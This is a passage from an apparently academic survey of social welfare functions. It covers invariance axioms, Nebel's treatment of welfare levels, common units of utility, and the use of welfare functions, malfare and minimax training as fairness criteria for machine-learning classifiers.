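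The numbers are the same as at the start, but the ranking has reversed. The usual version of independence forbids this because it makes the ranking depend only on the numbers. Morreau and Weymark apply independence and Pareto indifference only when the scale stays the same, so each scale has its own welfare ordering. The invariance condition then only translates one scale's ordering into another's. For the first scale, the official may adopt any ordering that her remaining axioms permit. The 1977 theorem on adding utilities, for example, no longer holds, because strong Pareto and anonymity alone allow countless rules.

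Morreau and Weymark say that this avoids Arrow's conclusion even when utilities are ordinal and not comparable between people, because the interpretation contains more information than people's preferences. It can, but if the official can learn from the interpretation that Ann's life would be excellent and Ben's poor, she can compare their welfare after all. This seems closer to Sen's original remedy, giving the official more information, than to a new way around Arrow's theorem.

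### Welfare as a quantity with a unit

Nebel objects that using a different functional for each scale means giving up on a single rule that works in any unit. He proposes instead that welfare levels are quantities like mass. A mass is distinct from the number that measures it, so 5 kilograms and 5,000 grams are the same mass. On this view, switching from utils to shmutils leaves the utility vector unchanged, but doubling everyone's welfare produces a different vector, which the official may rank differently.

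Any constants in her rule need units too. The sufficiency threshold of 50 utils becomes 500 shmutils if one util equals ten shmutils. The Kolm–Pollak rules, which add up −e^(−λu), need a λ measured per util, because an exponent must be a number without units. With λ at 0.05 per util, the official chooses X from the three original options. Switching to shmutils multiplies every utility by ten but changes λ to 0.005 per shmutil, so she still chooses X. If everyone really became ten times as well off, λ would stay at 0.05 per util and she would choose Y.

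Nebel uses the analogy of a tree that starts at 1 metre and doubles in height every year. Ann grows one tree for one year and another for two, so their average height is 3 metres. Bob grows two trees for a year and nine months each, and they average about 3.4 metres. If all these periods were twelve times as long, Ann's average would be higher than Bob's, but nobody would conclude from this reversal that the year is a natural unit of time. The growth law contains a constant, the tree's doubling time, which we can state as one year or as twelve months.

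This answers the charge that a rule like Kolm–Pollak presupposes a natural unit of welfare. It also allows an official to give continuous priority to the worse off when some people's welfare is below zero, which unit invariance had ruled out. But someone has to specify the constant λ. Physicists can measure the gravitational constant, whereas the only evidence for a particular value of λ is people's judgments about distributions.

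### Doing without numbers

In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel replaces the numbers with the welfare levels themselves and the relations between them. If the official can only compare levels, the input to a rule is a set of levels and an order on it, with no differences or ratios for her to misuse. The invariance conditions can still be stated, but they now require her to rank options the same way after certain real changes in people's welfare, rather than after changes of scale.

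This also casts doubt on the 1977 argument for adding utilities, which used anonymity to treat (0, 3) and (3, 0) as equally good. If levels are not comparable between people, no fact makes Ann's 3 the same level as Ben's 3, so the official can't swap their levels. She can swap only gains and losses, so she needs a stronger axiom, under which the ranking of two options depends on the sizes of the gains and losses but not on who has them.

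The result follows almost immediately from the stronger axiom. Suppose a move from A to B gives Ann a gain and Ben an equal loss. The move back gives Ben the gain and Ann the loss. By the axiom, B is at least as good as A exactly when A is at least as good as B, so they tie. Nebel shows that this axiom and strong Pareto imply the utilitarian ranking without any invariance condition. He considers the axiom nearly equivalent to that conclusion.

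### Headcount-then-Leximin

Nebel constructs a rule, *Headcount-then-Leximin*, that uses a fixed welfare level, θ. The option with more people above θ is better, and if the numbers are equal, the rule ranks the options by leximin. The rule therefore sometimes favours the worse-off person in a conflict and sometimes the better-off one, although the leximin-or-leximax dilemma seemed to show that an official who can compare only levels must always favour the worse-off person or always favour the better-off one.

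The rule satisfies strong Pareto, because making someone better off never reduces the headcount, and if the headcount stays the same, leximin ranks the improvement higher. It also satisfies anonymity, and it satisfies separability because an unaffected person adds the same amount to both headcounts. It requires only comparisons of levels.

Let θ be 5. The options (2, 9) and (1, 10) each have one person above θ, so leximin applies, and (2, 9) wins because it is better for the worse-off person. Between (2, 3) and (1, 1,000), only the second option has anyone above θ, so it wins. The four levels are in the same order in both conflicts, so the invariance condition would require the same person to prevail in both.

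Among the original options, the official chooses Y if θ is 4.5, because each option then has two people above θ and the worst-off person is better off in Y than in the others. She chooses Z if θ is 6.5 and X if θ is 7.5. So even without any measure of gains and losses, she can choose any of the three, depending on θ.

A ranking of welfare levels seems to be enough for the official to single out θ. Nebel answers the objection that it takes more by comparing her to a collector who wants only rocks above a certain grade on the Mohs scale of hardness. The scale only ranks rocks, and the grade is special because of the collector's preference. In practice, the official could choose a particular life as her benchmark and ask whether each person is better off than that.

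The rule is hard to accept as a moral view. With θ at 5, it ranks (1, 5.1) above (4.9, 4.9), which leaves one person in misery to lift the other just over the threshold. But Nebel needs the rule only as a counterexample, and it is enough to show that the dilemma comes from the invariance condition and not from a lack of information.

Nebel adapts an idea of Christian List's to avoid Arrow's theorem in the same way, with a separate level for each person and no comparisons of welfare between people. The official counts how many people are above their own levels and uses one person's welfare to break ties. Nebel insists that this doesn't compare different people's welfare, just as we can say that one object is hotter than the boiling point of water and another weighs less than a kilogram without comparing temperature with weight. He is right, but the rule still gives equal weight to each person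 who is above their level, so Baccelli's point that relative utilitarianism compares people indirectly seems to apply here too.

### The principle behind the conditions

If the conditions don't follow from measurement, they need some other support. Nebel derives them all from one principle, *Automorphism Invariance*, under which the ranking of options must never change when an automorphism is applied to welfare levels. An automorphism replaces each level with another in a way that preserves every relation between levels. If levels have only an order, any replacement that preserves the order is an automorphism. If they also have ratios, only multiplying them all by the same factor qualifies. The principle therefore rules out giving any level special status, as θ and the sufficiency threshold have.

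One argument for invariance appeals to the limits of what we can know. If we can tell how well off people are only by comparing them with one another, we could never find out that everyone is twice as well off as we thought. If that difference affected the correct ranking of options, we might never know the ranking. Nebel replies that nothing guarantees we can know it, and that we would still know part of it, for example that an option is better than another if it is better for everyone.

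A bolder argument is that a world with everyone's welfare doubled would not really be different from ours. Some philosophers similarly hold that it makes no sense to suppose that everything has twice its actual mass, because the laws of physics would make the doubling undetectable. But in physics we can establish the laws first and then work out which differences they make undetectable, whereas in ethics the rule for ranking outcomes is what is in dispute. If (45, 45) is better than (60, 30), but (90, 90) isn't better than (120, 60), then our judgements about the options may be evidence about which situation we are in. Nebel adds that two possibilities can be distinct even if we can't tell them apart, as the real world and a perfect illusion are.

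Nebel concedes that, other things being equal, rules that satisfy the principle are preferable to rules with special levels, because they are simpler and don't require facts about welfare that we may be unable to detect. Some violations of the principle are absurd. For example, an official who knows only each person's ranking could pick one arbitrary utility function for each person and add up the results, which effectively makes every level special. A single threshold is a much smaller departure, and he thinks a strong enough moral case can justify it.

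His argument refutes the claim that the invariance conditions follow from logic or good measurement, but it is less helpful to an official who has to act. If her evidence establishes only ratios of welfare, she can't distinguish (45, 45) from (90, 90), so she can't apply a rule with a threshold at 50 unless she can recognise at least one life as being at the threshold. If she can't, an invariance condition is still a sensible restriction on which rules she uses, though it doesn't show which outcomes are better.

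Those who favour generalised means cannot easily object to special levels, because their own rules need a zero. Nebel asks why the level at which a life becomes worth living could matter morally if no other level could. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, also doubts that choosing a zero is enough to make ratios of welfare meaningful. The Celsius scale has a zero, but its ratios compare only distances from the freezing point of water. Likewise, if the official puts zero at a life that is neither good nor bad, her ratios compare distances from that life. They are ratios of welfare only if such a life contains zero welfare, which she has to show.

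### Where comparisons between people come from

Most of these arguments assume that the official can compare people's welfare in some way. Economists have been uneasy about this since Robbins. Arrow once said he would like to be a utilitarian but had nowhere to get the utilities from, and added, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." Nebel takes up this complaint in *Extensive measurement in social choice*. We can add two masses by putting the objects together on a scale, but it is unclear what the sum of two people's intelligence would be. To justify adding up people's welfare, a utilitarian has to show that welfare is more like mass than like intelligence.

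One source of interpersonal comparisons is the extended sympathy described earlier, which Sen, Arrow, Harsanyi and several others have used or defended. By itself, it supports only comparisons of utility levels.

Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, instead construct a measure from each person's preferences and attributes, such as income, health and leisure. The measure must satisfy two principles. Under the *Same History Principle*, two people with the same attributes and preferences are equally well off. Under the *Deference Principle*, one set of attributes gives a person at least as much well-being as another exactly when that person weakly prefers it.

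The first principle also makes some gains comparable between people. Suppose Ann would gain more from a move from A to B than from a move from C to D. If Ben has the same preferences as Ann, and would have the same attributes as her under C and under D, then her gain from A to B is also larger than his gain from C to D. Anyone who accepts the principle and compares gains within one life must therefore accept some comparisons of gains between people.

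People with different preferences are harder to compare. One approach uses their preferences between gambles. Another, the equivalence approach, compares situations that each person considers just as good as his or her own. In one version, the official asks what income in full health would be as good for a person as his or her actual life. Suppose Ann is ill and has £40,000 a year, which is as good for her as £25,000 in full health. Ben is healthy and has £30,000, so he counts as better off. But suppose also that £32,000 with Ann's illness would be as good for Ben as his actual life. Comparing them at her state of health then gives £40,000 for Ann and £32,000 for Ben, so she counts as better off. Their preferences don't determine which state of health to use.

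Adler and Decancq acknowledge other choices of this kind. The official must balance accuracy against simplicity when deciding which attributes to include, and Adler and Decancq know of no rigorous account of how to do so. She must also "launder" preferences that are sadistic or rest on false information. These decisions all come before any axiom applies and are partly moral.

### Comparability as a common unit

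In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) look for comparability in people's ordinary preferences over outcomes. They begin with a remark by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa (1957) that there seems to be no "outside thing" against which two people's utilities could both be measured. There is one when each person's utility is the amount of some good plus a number that depends on everything else. An extra unit of the good then raises any person's utility by 1, whatever outcome they start from, so it can serve as a common unit of measurement.

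The paper generalises this from goods to any systematic way of changing the state of society. Let φₜ(x) be the state that results from making t units of the change to state x. Making no change must leave x as it is, and making t units and then s units must be the same as making t + s units at once. The change is a unit for a person's utility function u if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

whenever the change is possible. Utilities are *interpersonally comparable* if a single change is a unit for all of them.

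Every sufficiently smooth utility function has some unit of this kind, but several functions may not share one. For example, if Ann and Ben have the same preferences but his utility is always double hers, any change that adds 1 to hers adds 2 to his. Apart from a technical condition, a group has a common unit exactly when, at every state, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. Three selfish people dividing a fixed cake therefore have no common unit, whatever utilities the official assigns them, because no change benefits all three.

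Caradonna and Raines prove that if there is a common unit, and the official accepts independence, strong Pareto and anonymity and uses only the comparisons of gains and losses that the unit makes possible, then she must add the utilities. Their proof closely follows the one by d'Aspremont and Gevers. The main advance is that the official no longer has to assume unit comparability without saying where it comes from.

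The old objection that she ignores who is worse off still applies, because a common unit lets her compare people's gains but not their welfare levels.

The test can still identify sums of utilities that have no common unit. Suppose three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2 and spend them in different proportions on two goods. The official can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. A standard measure expresses each household's welfare in money at fixed reference prices. The sum of these amounts falls by about 1.55 if the first good is taxed and 1.31 if the second is, so taxing the second good looks better. But these utilities have no common unit, whereas their logarithms have one, namely an equal percentage increase in everybody's consumption. The sum of the logarithms falls by about 0.65 if the first good is taxed and 0.88 if the second is, which reverses the ranking.

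This percentage unit has distributive consequences because it counts 1 per cent more consumption as the same gain for every household. An extra pound therefore counts twice as much for the household with an income of 1 as for the one with an income of 2. That weighting may be sensible, but the existence of the unit doesn't justify it.

### When several units qualify

If Ann and Ben each care only about their own income, almost any pair of utility functions has a common unit. Suppose the official measures Ann's utility in pounds and Ben's in pence. A package that gives Ann £1 and Ben 1p raises both utilities by 1, so they are comparable by this definition. If the official adds these utilities, she will take £1 from Ann to give Ben 2p. A package of £1 for each is an equally valid unit by the definition, and using it would lead the official to value their pounds equally. Anonymity doesn't settle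 which unit to use, because it applies only after the official has fixed the utilities.

Preferences over gambles restrict the choice more, but still allow familiar alternatives. Suppose the utilities for X, Y and Z come from people's choices between gambles. Everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes, which give each person utilities of 10 and 0. Another outcome, M, gives person 1 a utility of 2 and the other two people 8. The official could use the change from worst to best, from worst to M, or from M to best as her unit.

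| Common unit | Resulting rule | X | Y | Z | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift probability from the worst outcome to the best | Relative utilitarianism | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.70 | X |
| Shift probability from the worst outcome to M | Harsanyi's sum, with weights of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8 | 2.63 | 3.38 | 3.25 | Y |
| Raise the probability of every outcome except the worst by the same percentage | Nash welfare | 72 | 120 | 147 | Z |

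In the second row, a given shift of probability benefits person 1 only a quarter as much as it benefits each of the others on the original scale. Treating the shift as an equal gain for everyone therefore gives person 1's utility four times the weight of anyone else's. In the third row, the change raises everyone's utility by the same percentage. The comparable utilities are then the logarithms of the original utilities, and adding them ranks the options by the product of the original utilities.

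Caradonna and Raines prove that in a sufficiently diverse society, the only other common units for such preferences are mixtures of these kinds of change. This gives von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and their logarithms a better claim to be added than, say, their square roots. It doesn't fully settle Sen and Weymark's question of whether these utilities measure how well off people are, and Caradonna and Raines expressly don't claim to measure what people feel. The result also doesn't determine which unit to use. The official has to add utilities whichever unit she picks, but in picking one she already chooses between X, Y and Z, and Caradonna and Raines accept that this takes further economic or moral considerations.

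## Welfare functions as fairness criteria for classifiers

Banks, hospitals and courts use programs called *classifiers* to sort people, for example into loan applicants who will repay and those who won't. A classifier learns from past cases by looking for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on them. An official who runs one has a record of whom it approved and whom it misjudged, which she can break down by sex, race or some other grouping, but she seldom has data on people's utilities.

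### Parity constraints

Most work on fair classifiers requires some kind of equality between groups. In lending, *demographic parity* requires equal approval rates across groups. *Equalised odds* requires equal approval rates across groups among applicants who would repay, and separately among those who would default. The designer then looks for the most accurate classifier that meets the constraint.

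These constraints can conflict. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 50 per cent of one and 30 per cent of the other would repay. Under equalised odds, the gap between the groups' approval rates is 20 points multiplied by the difference between the classifier's approval rates for people who would repay and people who would default. To close the gap, the classifier must approve both kinds of applicant at the same rate, so its decisions no longer help to distinguish them. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) derives a lower bound on errors from this. With a gap of 10 points, the classifier misjudges at least 20 per cent of applicants. With no gap, it misjudges at least 40 per cent, and the official could do as well by refusing everybody.

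Parity constraints aren't explicitly about welfare, but some of them amount to equal welfare under extra assumptions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) works out what those assumptions are. For instance, equal approval rates among defaulters mean equal average utility among defaulters if approval is worth the same to defaulters in both groups, and so is refusal. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) similarly recovers demographic parity and equalised odds by choosing different definitions of how happy a decision makes someone. The assumptions can easily fail. If one group has savings and the other doesn't, a refused loan probably hurts the second group more, so losses would be unequal even at equal approval rates.

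### Why equality alone is not enough

A measure of equality ignores how well off people are, so by the Gini index, costs of (3, 3) are better than costs of (1, 2), even though both people are worse off. The index is the average gap over all pairs, including each person paired with themselves, divided by twice the mean, which gives 1/6 for (1, 2) and 0 for (3, 3). Hall and colleagues point out that the Jain index, the Hoover index and the coefficient of variation give the same ranking.

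Parity constraints can also rule out a classifier that is better for both groups. A demand for equal error rates allows rates of 30 per cent for both groups but excludes rates of 10 and 20 per cent. A designer who also wants accuracy may still end up with the worse classifier if the constraint excludes every better one.

A welfare function avoids this by accounting for both the level and the distribution of benefits. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), Hoda Heidari and colleagues argued for this using four imaginary models that give five people different benefits, such as predicted salaries.

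| Model | Benefits | Average | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0.80 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.884 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.996 |

An inequality index ranks A above D and ranks A and C equally. Yet four of the five people are much better off under D than under A, and the fifth loses less than 3 per cent. The average of square roots, one of the welfare functions Heidari and colleagues consider, ranks the models C, D, A, B. Maximin, like the inequality index, ranks A above D, but a generalised mean does so only if p is below about −64.

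### A welfare floor in training

Heidari and colleagues' method minimises prediction errors while requiring the average of people's benefits, each raised to a power between 0 and 1, to be at least a threshold τ. With suitable definitions of benefit, a computer can solve this problem exactly and quickly.

They tested it on the COMPAS dataset, which records whether criminal defendants reoffended. They gave a correct prediction a benefit of 1, an undeservedly harsh one 0, and an undeservedly lenient one 1.5. Raising τ reduced both accuracy and inequality between individuals. The gap between racial groups in undeservedly harsh predictions also shrank, and reached zero once nobody received such a prediction. The model achieved this mostly by raising its predictions for everyone by the same amount, but the weight it gave to being male also went from negative to positive.

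On a second dataset, about crime in American neighbourhoods, this uniform rise showed a limit of the method. Adding a constant to all predictions makes everybody better off by the chosen measure but doesn't change the gap between mostly white and other neighbourhoods, so a high floor didn't keep that gap small.

Without the accuracy objective, the best classifier by this welfare function gives everyone the favourable label, because the function counts only the people being classified. A lenient prediction helps a defendant, but if he goes on to commit a crime, the sum leaves out his victim's loss. Accuracy has to stand in for the interests of everyone else, and τ determines how far it can do so. The axioms behind the welfare function don't determine what τ should be, so much of the moral choice remains outside the function.

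### Tighter parity can leave every group worse off

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, asked how tightening a parity constraint affects people. They used a support vector machine, which draws a straight boundary between approvals and refusals. The constraint limits how strongly group membership may vary with people's distance from the boundary, a measure often used in place of parity because it is easier to compute. They measured a group's welfare by the share of its members approved.

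Lowering the cap shifts the boundary. Many small changes move it past nobody, so all decisions stay the same, even though the classifier fits the data less well and has a better fairness score. When the boundary eventually passes someone and that person goes from approval to refusal, their group is worse off, the other group has gained nothing, and the designer's loss has risen. Hu and Chen give exact conditions for when this happens, and show that tightening can also lower the approval rates of both groups. They conclude that a designer who always prefers the tighter constraint violates the Pareto principle.

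Their experiment used the Adult dataset to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, with men and women as the groups. The constraint affected the solution only when the cap was below about 0.175. As they lowered the cap further, both groups' welfare rose at some points and fell at others, and some caps left both men and women worse off than a slightly higher cap did.

This shows that more parity isn't always better, but not that parity constraints usually do harm. It also depends on counting every approval as a gain for the applicant. An applicant who would have defaulted may be better off being refused. If so, a classifier that approves fewer such people would lower measured welfare without making them worse off.

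Hu and Chen also ask which welfare weights would make a given set of decisions optimal. At an optimum, giving a little more of the good to anyone must raise weighted welfare by the same amount. So if Ann would gain twice as much from it as Ben, the allocation is optimal only if Ben's welfare counts twice as much as hers. Even a designer who only minimises errors therefore acts as if some people's welfare counted for more. This doesn't mean she holds those values, but critics can object to the specific weights her decisions imply.

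### What someone behind the veil would choose

*Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (Liang and Lu, 2024) rejects the idea that parity can be defended as the choice of someone who doesn't know which group she will belong to. In the paper's model, this person calculates each group's expected utility, applies an increasing function that may flatten out as utility rises, and averages the results. A linear function gives Harsanyi's sum, and a more curved one puts more weight on the worse-off group.

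In their main example, a hospital knows only which of two equally large groups a patient belongs to. For instance, 80 per cent of one group might need a treatment, compared with 20 per cent of the other. A patient's utility is 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Policy | Utility of the mostly ill group | Utility of the mostly healthy group |
|---|---|---|
| Treat only the mostly ill group | 0.8 | 0.8 |
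| Treat everyone | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Treat nobody | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Treat a random half of each group | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Treating only the mostly ill group is at least as good for both groups as any other policy, and it leaves them equally well off. But equalised odds forbids it, because patients with the same needs have different chances of treatment depending on their group. It allows only policies that treat both groups at the same rate, such as the other three. The treatment rates here differ by 100 percentage points, so loosening the constraint would not permit the policy unless the designer dropped the constraint altogether.

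Liang and Lu generalise this to demographic parity and two other constraints. For any designer who maximises accuracy under one of the constraints, and any designer who chooses behind the veil, there is some population on which their choices differ. They may agree on other populations. For example, if 80 per cent of each group need the treatment, treating everyone suits both designers.

The proof relies on populations where group membership is the only information the algorithm has. Many people would object to a hospital that treats patients by race alone, whatever the averages, and parity constraints may reflect that objection. Liang and Lu accept that the constraints could have another justification. The result also assumes that people differ in which decision suits them. If everybody wanted the same decision and everybody could have it, the designer behind the veil would give it to everybody,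 which satisfies all four constraints.

Maximising a welfare function sometimes leads to parity by itself. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) studied when this happens for alpha fairness, the engineers' name for the Atkinson rules. Maximising alpha fairness can justify demographic parity or equalised odds under certain conditions, but often requires departing from them. *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), a workshop volume, concludes more hopefully from the same work that a suitable degree of inequality aversion can bring several groups to a desired level of parity at once, so designers could train neural networks on the welfare function and parity would follow. But a designer who picks the degree of inequality aversion because it yields the parity she wants is no longer using welfare to justify parity.

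### Malfare

All these proposals need utilities, but machine learning normally minimises *losses*, such as error rates. One solution is to subtract each group's error rate from 1 and apply a welfare function to the resulting accuracies. In *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, Cyrus Cousins argued in 2021 that designers should instead aggregate the losses directly into a measure of overall harm, *malfare*, and minimise that. The two approaches can favour different classifiers, as they do when two classifiers have these error rates for two equally weighted groups.

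| Criterion | (0.10, 0.40) | (0.27, 0.27) | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.250 | 0.270 | (0.10, 0.40) |
| Malfare with p = 2 | 0.292 | 0.270 | (0.27, 0.27) |
| Largest error | 0.400 | 0.270 | (0.27, 0.27) |
| Product of accuracies | 0.540 | 0.533 | (0.10, 0.40) |
| Lowest accuracy | 0.600 | 0.730 | (0.27, 0.27) |

Malfare with p = 2, which is the square root of the average squared error, favours the equal classifier, while the product of accuracies favours the unequal one. Average error and average accuracy rank classifiers the same way, since a lower average error means a higher average accuracy. The highest error and the lowest accuracy also give the same ranking as each other.

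Changing p for the accuracies doesn't remove the conflict. With p = −1, the equal classifier has the higher harmonic mean, 0.73 to 0.72. But if better data halve all the error rates, the accuracies become (0.95, 0.80) and (0.865, 0.865), and the unequal classifier then has the higher harmonic mean. The malfare ranking stays the same, because halving every loss scales both classifiers' malfare by the same factor.

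The difference grows as classifiers improve. Suppose two classifiers have group error rates of (0.010, 0.040) and (0.027, 0.027). A generalised mean of accuracies ranks the equal classifier higher only if p is below about −16.5, because all the accuracies are close to 1 and the groups therefore count as almost equally well off. Malfare still reflects the fact that one group's error rate is four times the other's. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) gives a similar reason for comparing groups by the ratio of their losses, which can show disproportionate harm at low error rates even when the gap between the losses is small.

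Both views are mathematically valid, but they put the meaningful zero in different places, at no errors for malfare and at no correct decisions for accuracy. If each error is a serious harm, such as a wrongful arrest, zero errors seems the more natural starting point. But a group's error rate is only a rough measure of how badly its members fare, because it counts a wrongly approved loan the same as a wrongly refused one.

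### The axioms for malfare

Malfare uses the axioms behind the generalised means, with losses in place of utilities. Anonymity has to change, because groups can have different weights. It now requires that only losses and weights matter, and that merging groups with equal losses changes nothing. Together with strong Pareto, continuity, separability and invariance to the unit of loss, this again leads to a sum. If g groups have losses x₁, x₂, …, x_g and weights w₁, w₂, …, w_g that add up to 1, malfare must be an increasing function of

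w₁f(x₁) + w₂f(x₂) + … + w_g f(x_g),

where f is a power or a logarithm, with a minus sign in front if the power is negative.

Cousins added two conditions that determine the value of the result as well as the ranking. *Multiplicative linearity* requires the result to double when every loss doubles. The average of the squared error rates fails this test, since it rises from 0.085 to 0.34 when error rates of 0.10 and 0.40 double, but its square root passes. *Unit scale* requires a result of 1 when every group has a loss of 1, which excludes multiples such as three times the square root. Together with the other conditions, these two leave only the generalised means. A malfare of 0.292 is then in the same units as the error rates, so the official can say that one group is above it and the other below.

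For harms, p must be at least 1, whereas for utilities it must be at most 1. The bound reverses because, under the Pigou–Dalton principle, moving errors from the group with a rate of 0.40 to the group with 0.10 until both have 0.25 should not increase malfare. With p = 0.5, the unequal rates score 0.225 and the equal ones 0.25, so a designer minimising malfare would prefer the unequal rates. With p = 2, the unequal rates score 0.292 and the equal ones still score 0.25. When p is above 1, each additional error counts for more in a group that already has more errors.

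Cousins (2023), in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, reached the same family from weaker axioms. The transfer principle, for example, now requires only that some transfer between the best-off and worst-off groups does no harm. The paper also offers optional axioms for welfare that narrow the range of p:

- If a gain must always count, even when another group is at zero, p has to be above 0.
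- If welfare must fall to zero whenever any group's utility does, p has to be 0 or less.
- If welfare must stay finite however much one group gains, p has to be below 0.

The last condition addresses Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gets so much utility from resources that a utilitarian would give it everything. If two groups have equal weight and one has a utility of 1, the harmonic mean can't exceed 2, however high the other group's utility is. All three conditions have some appeal, but the first is incompatible with each of the others. They are a good way to explain what a choice of p means, but they don't determine which p to choose.

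### What a learning guarantee promises

A classifier may do well on the cases it learned from and badly on new ones. The standard way to address this is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which determines how many examples a learner needs to come close to the best available classifier with high probability. Cousins extended this idea from average error to malfare. With enough examples from each group, the malfare on the data is close to the malfare in the population, with high probability. The guarantee holds simultaneously for all classifiers under consideration, all weights and every p of at least 1, so the official can look at the results before choosing p.

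The proof works because malfare never magnifies measurement errors. If the estimate of each group's loss is off by at most 0.02, the malfare is off by at most 0.02, whatever p is. Welfare functions lack this property. Suppose a majority with two-thirds of the weight has a utility of 0.999, and a minority with one-third has 0.001. The geometric mean is about 0.10. Mistaking the minority's utility for 0.008, an error of less than 0.01, doubles the geometric mean to about 0.20. Cousins later showed that learning to maximise welfare is still feasible, but that the number of examples required may grow exponentially as p or the smallest group's weight approaches 0. Nash welfare is therefore among the hardest members of the family to learn.

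The guarantee is weak for small groups because it contains a term that depends on the number of examples per group. With five groups of 400 people each, losses between 0 and 1, and 95 per cent confidence, this term is about 0.23, which is nearly as large as the error rates in the example above.

The 2021 paper's experiment shows the same difficulty. Cousins trained a support vector machine on the Adult data with five racial groups and raised p from 1 to 32. The population was 85 per cent white, and at p = 1 the classifier did poorly for small and marginalised groups. As p rose, losses fell first for the Black group and then, at higher values, fell sharply for the Native American group, which made up under 1 per cent of the population. Losses for white and Asian people generally rose. But the gap between performance on training data and new data also widened, because a high p makes the classifier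 depend heavily on a few hundred people.

More data about small groups would help, and the official can collect it without changing her values. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) separates the weight a planner gives to a group's errors from the group's share of the data. The planner learns more about a group by oversampling it, but this doesn't by itself give the group's errors more weight.

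### Training for the worst-off group

As p grows without limit, malfare approaches the largest loss of any group. Minimising that loss applies the maximin rule to harms, an approach computer scientists call *minimax group fairness* or *group distributionally robust optimisation*.

*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* presents minimizing the highest group loss as a game based on Rawls's veil of ignorance. One player designs a world, and an opponent then chooses the designer's position in it. The opponent always picks the worst position, so the designer makes that position as good as possible. A classifier can be trained the same way. The learner adjusts the classifier to reduce a weighted sum of the groups' losses, the opponent moves weight to the group with the highest loss, and they repeat these steps until neither can improve.

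Limiting how the opponent can weight the groups gives milder rules. If the opponent must leave each of two groups at least a quarter of the weight, error rates of 0.10 and 0.40 give a score of 0.325, a Gini-type weighted average. If the opponent can't move any weight, the learner minimises the ordinary average. Other restrictions lead to the generalised means.

Unlike a parity constraint, minimax never makes one group worse off merely to match another, so it ranks error rates of 0.10 and 0.20 above rates of 0.30 for both. It still often produces equality. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) considers allocating a scarce resource to the people with the highest predicted need, with a separate cut-off for each group. Except in degenerate cases, the max-min solution for two groups gives both the same expected benefit, because an official could otherwise move some of the resource to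 the group with less.

Equalizing error rates between subgroups can raise the overall error rate if a single classifier has to serve everyone. In a model from *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), one feature points to the right answer in both subgroups, and a second points to the right answer in the first subgroup but the wrong answer in the other. The linear classifier with the smallest worst-group error, the minimax classifier, ignores the second feature. If both features are equally informative, with average values one standard deviation from the boundary, its error rate is 16 per cent in both subgroups. The classifier that is most accurate for the first subgroup has error rates of 8 per cent there and 50 per cent in the other. If the first subgroup makes up 95 per cent of the population, choosing the minimax classifier instead raises the overall error rate from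 10 to 16 per cent. Separate classifiers could achieve 8 per cent in both subgroups, but whoever uses them would have to know which subgroup each person belongs to and be willing to treat the subgroups differently.

Like maximin, minimax also ignores everyone above the worst-off. Suppose one group's error rate can't fall below 0.30 because its records are unreliable. Then the official is indifferent between error rates of 0.05 and 0.29 for the other group. This worry is realistic, since even the artificial data that *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) uses to test minimax training methods have more random labels in some groups than in others, up to 10 per cent.

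*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) treats fair learning as bargaining between groups and maximises the smallest relative improvement any group receives, so a group with an unavoidably high loss doesn't automatically dominate the objective. But as with Nash welfare, improvement is measured from a starting point, and the designer's choice of that point needs to be justified.

### When groups take the place of people

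The theorems about welfare functions concern individuals, but Cousins's malfare and minimax training both apply these functions to group averages, which changes what the axioms mean. Suppose one group has two members with utilities of 1 and 9, and another has two with 4 each. The averages are 5 and 4, so maximin between groups helps the second group, although the worst-off person is in the first. A transfer from the person with 1 to the person with 9 would not change the first group's average, so it would not change the value of any welfare function of the averages.

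The result also depends on how the official divides the population into groups. If two groups have error rates of 0.20 and 0.25, minimax gives priority to the group with 0.25. But the other group may consist of two equal halves with rates of 0.05 and 0.35, and if the official lists these separately, the half with 0.35 gets priority. Cousins's axiom about merging groups doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to groups with equal losses. If the official kept subdividing the groups, she would eventually get back to individuals, but well before that she would have too little data to estimate each group's loss.

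Finally, anonymity no longer determines how much each person counts. The official can weight groups by size, as Cousins did in the experiment, so that each person counts equally when p is 1. If she instead weights the five groups in the Adult data equally, each Native American person counts about 89 times as much as each white person. Minimax does not use the weights, so a group of 400 people can determine the classifier for everyone. There may be good reasons to give some people more influence, such as a history of discrimination, but those reasons concern particular groups, so they cannot come from anonymity, which forbids the official to consider who is who.

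## Welfare functions in resource allocation and in training on many people's feedback

The grid operator in the earlier solar example has to curtail, or turn away, some of the electricity that households generate. Texas lost about 8 per cent of its potential solar output to curtailment in 2018. Hall and colleagues use this problem to show how an engineer can get from the axioms to a rule for an automated controller.

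In a small version with two households, Ann's panels can generate 10 kilowatts and Ben's can generate 4. Ben lives at the far end of the line, where each kilowatt strains the grid twice as much as one of Ann's, so the kilowatts the operator accepts from Ann plus twice those it accepts from Ben can total at most 12.

| Rule | Accepted from Ann | Accepted from Ben | Total turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
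| Least total curtailment (sum) | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal curtailment (maximin) | 8 | 2 | 4 |
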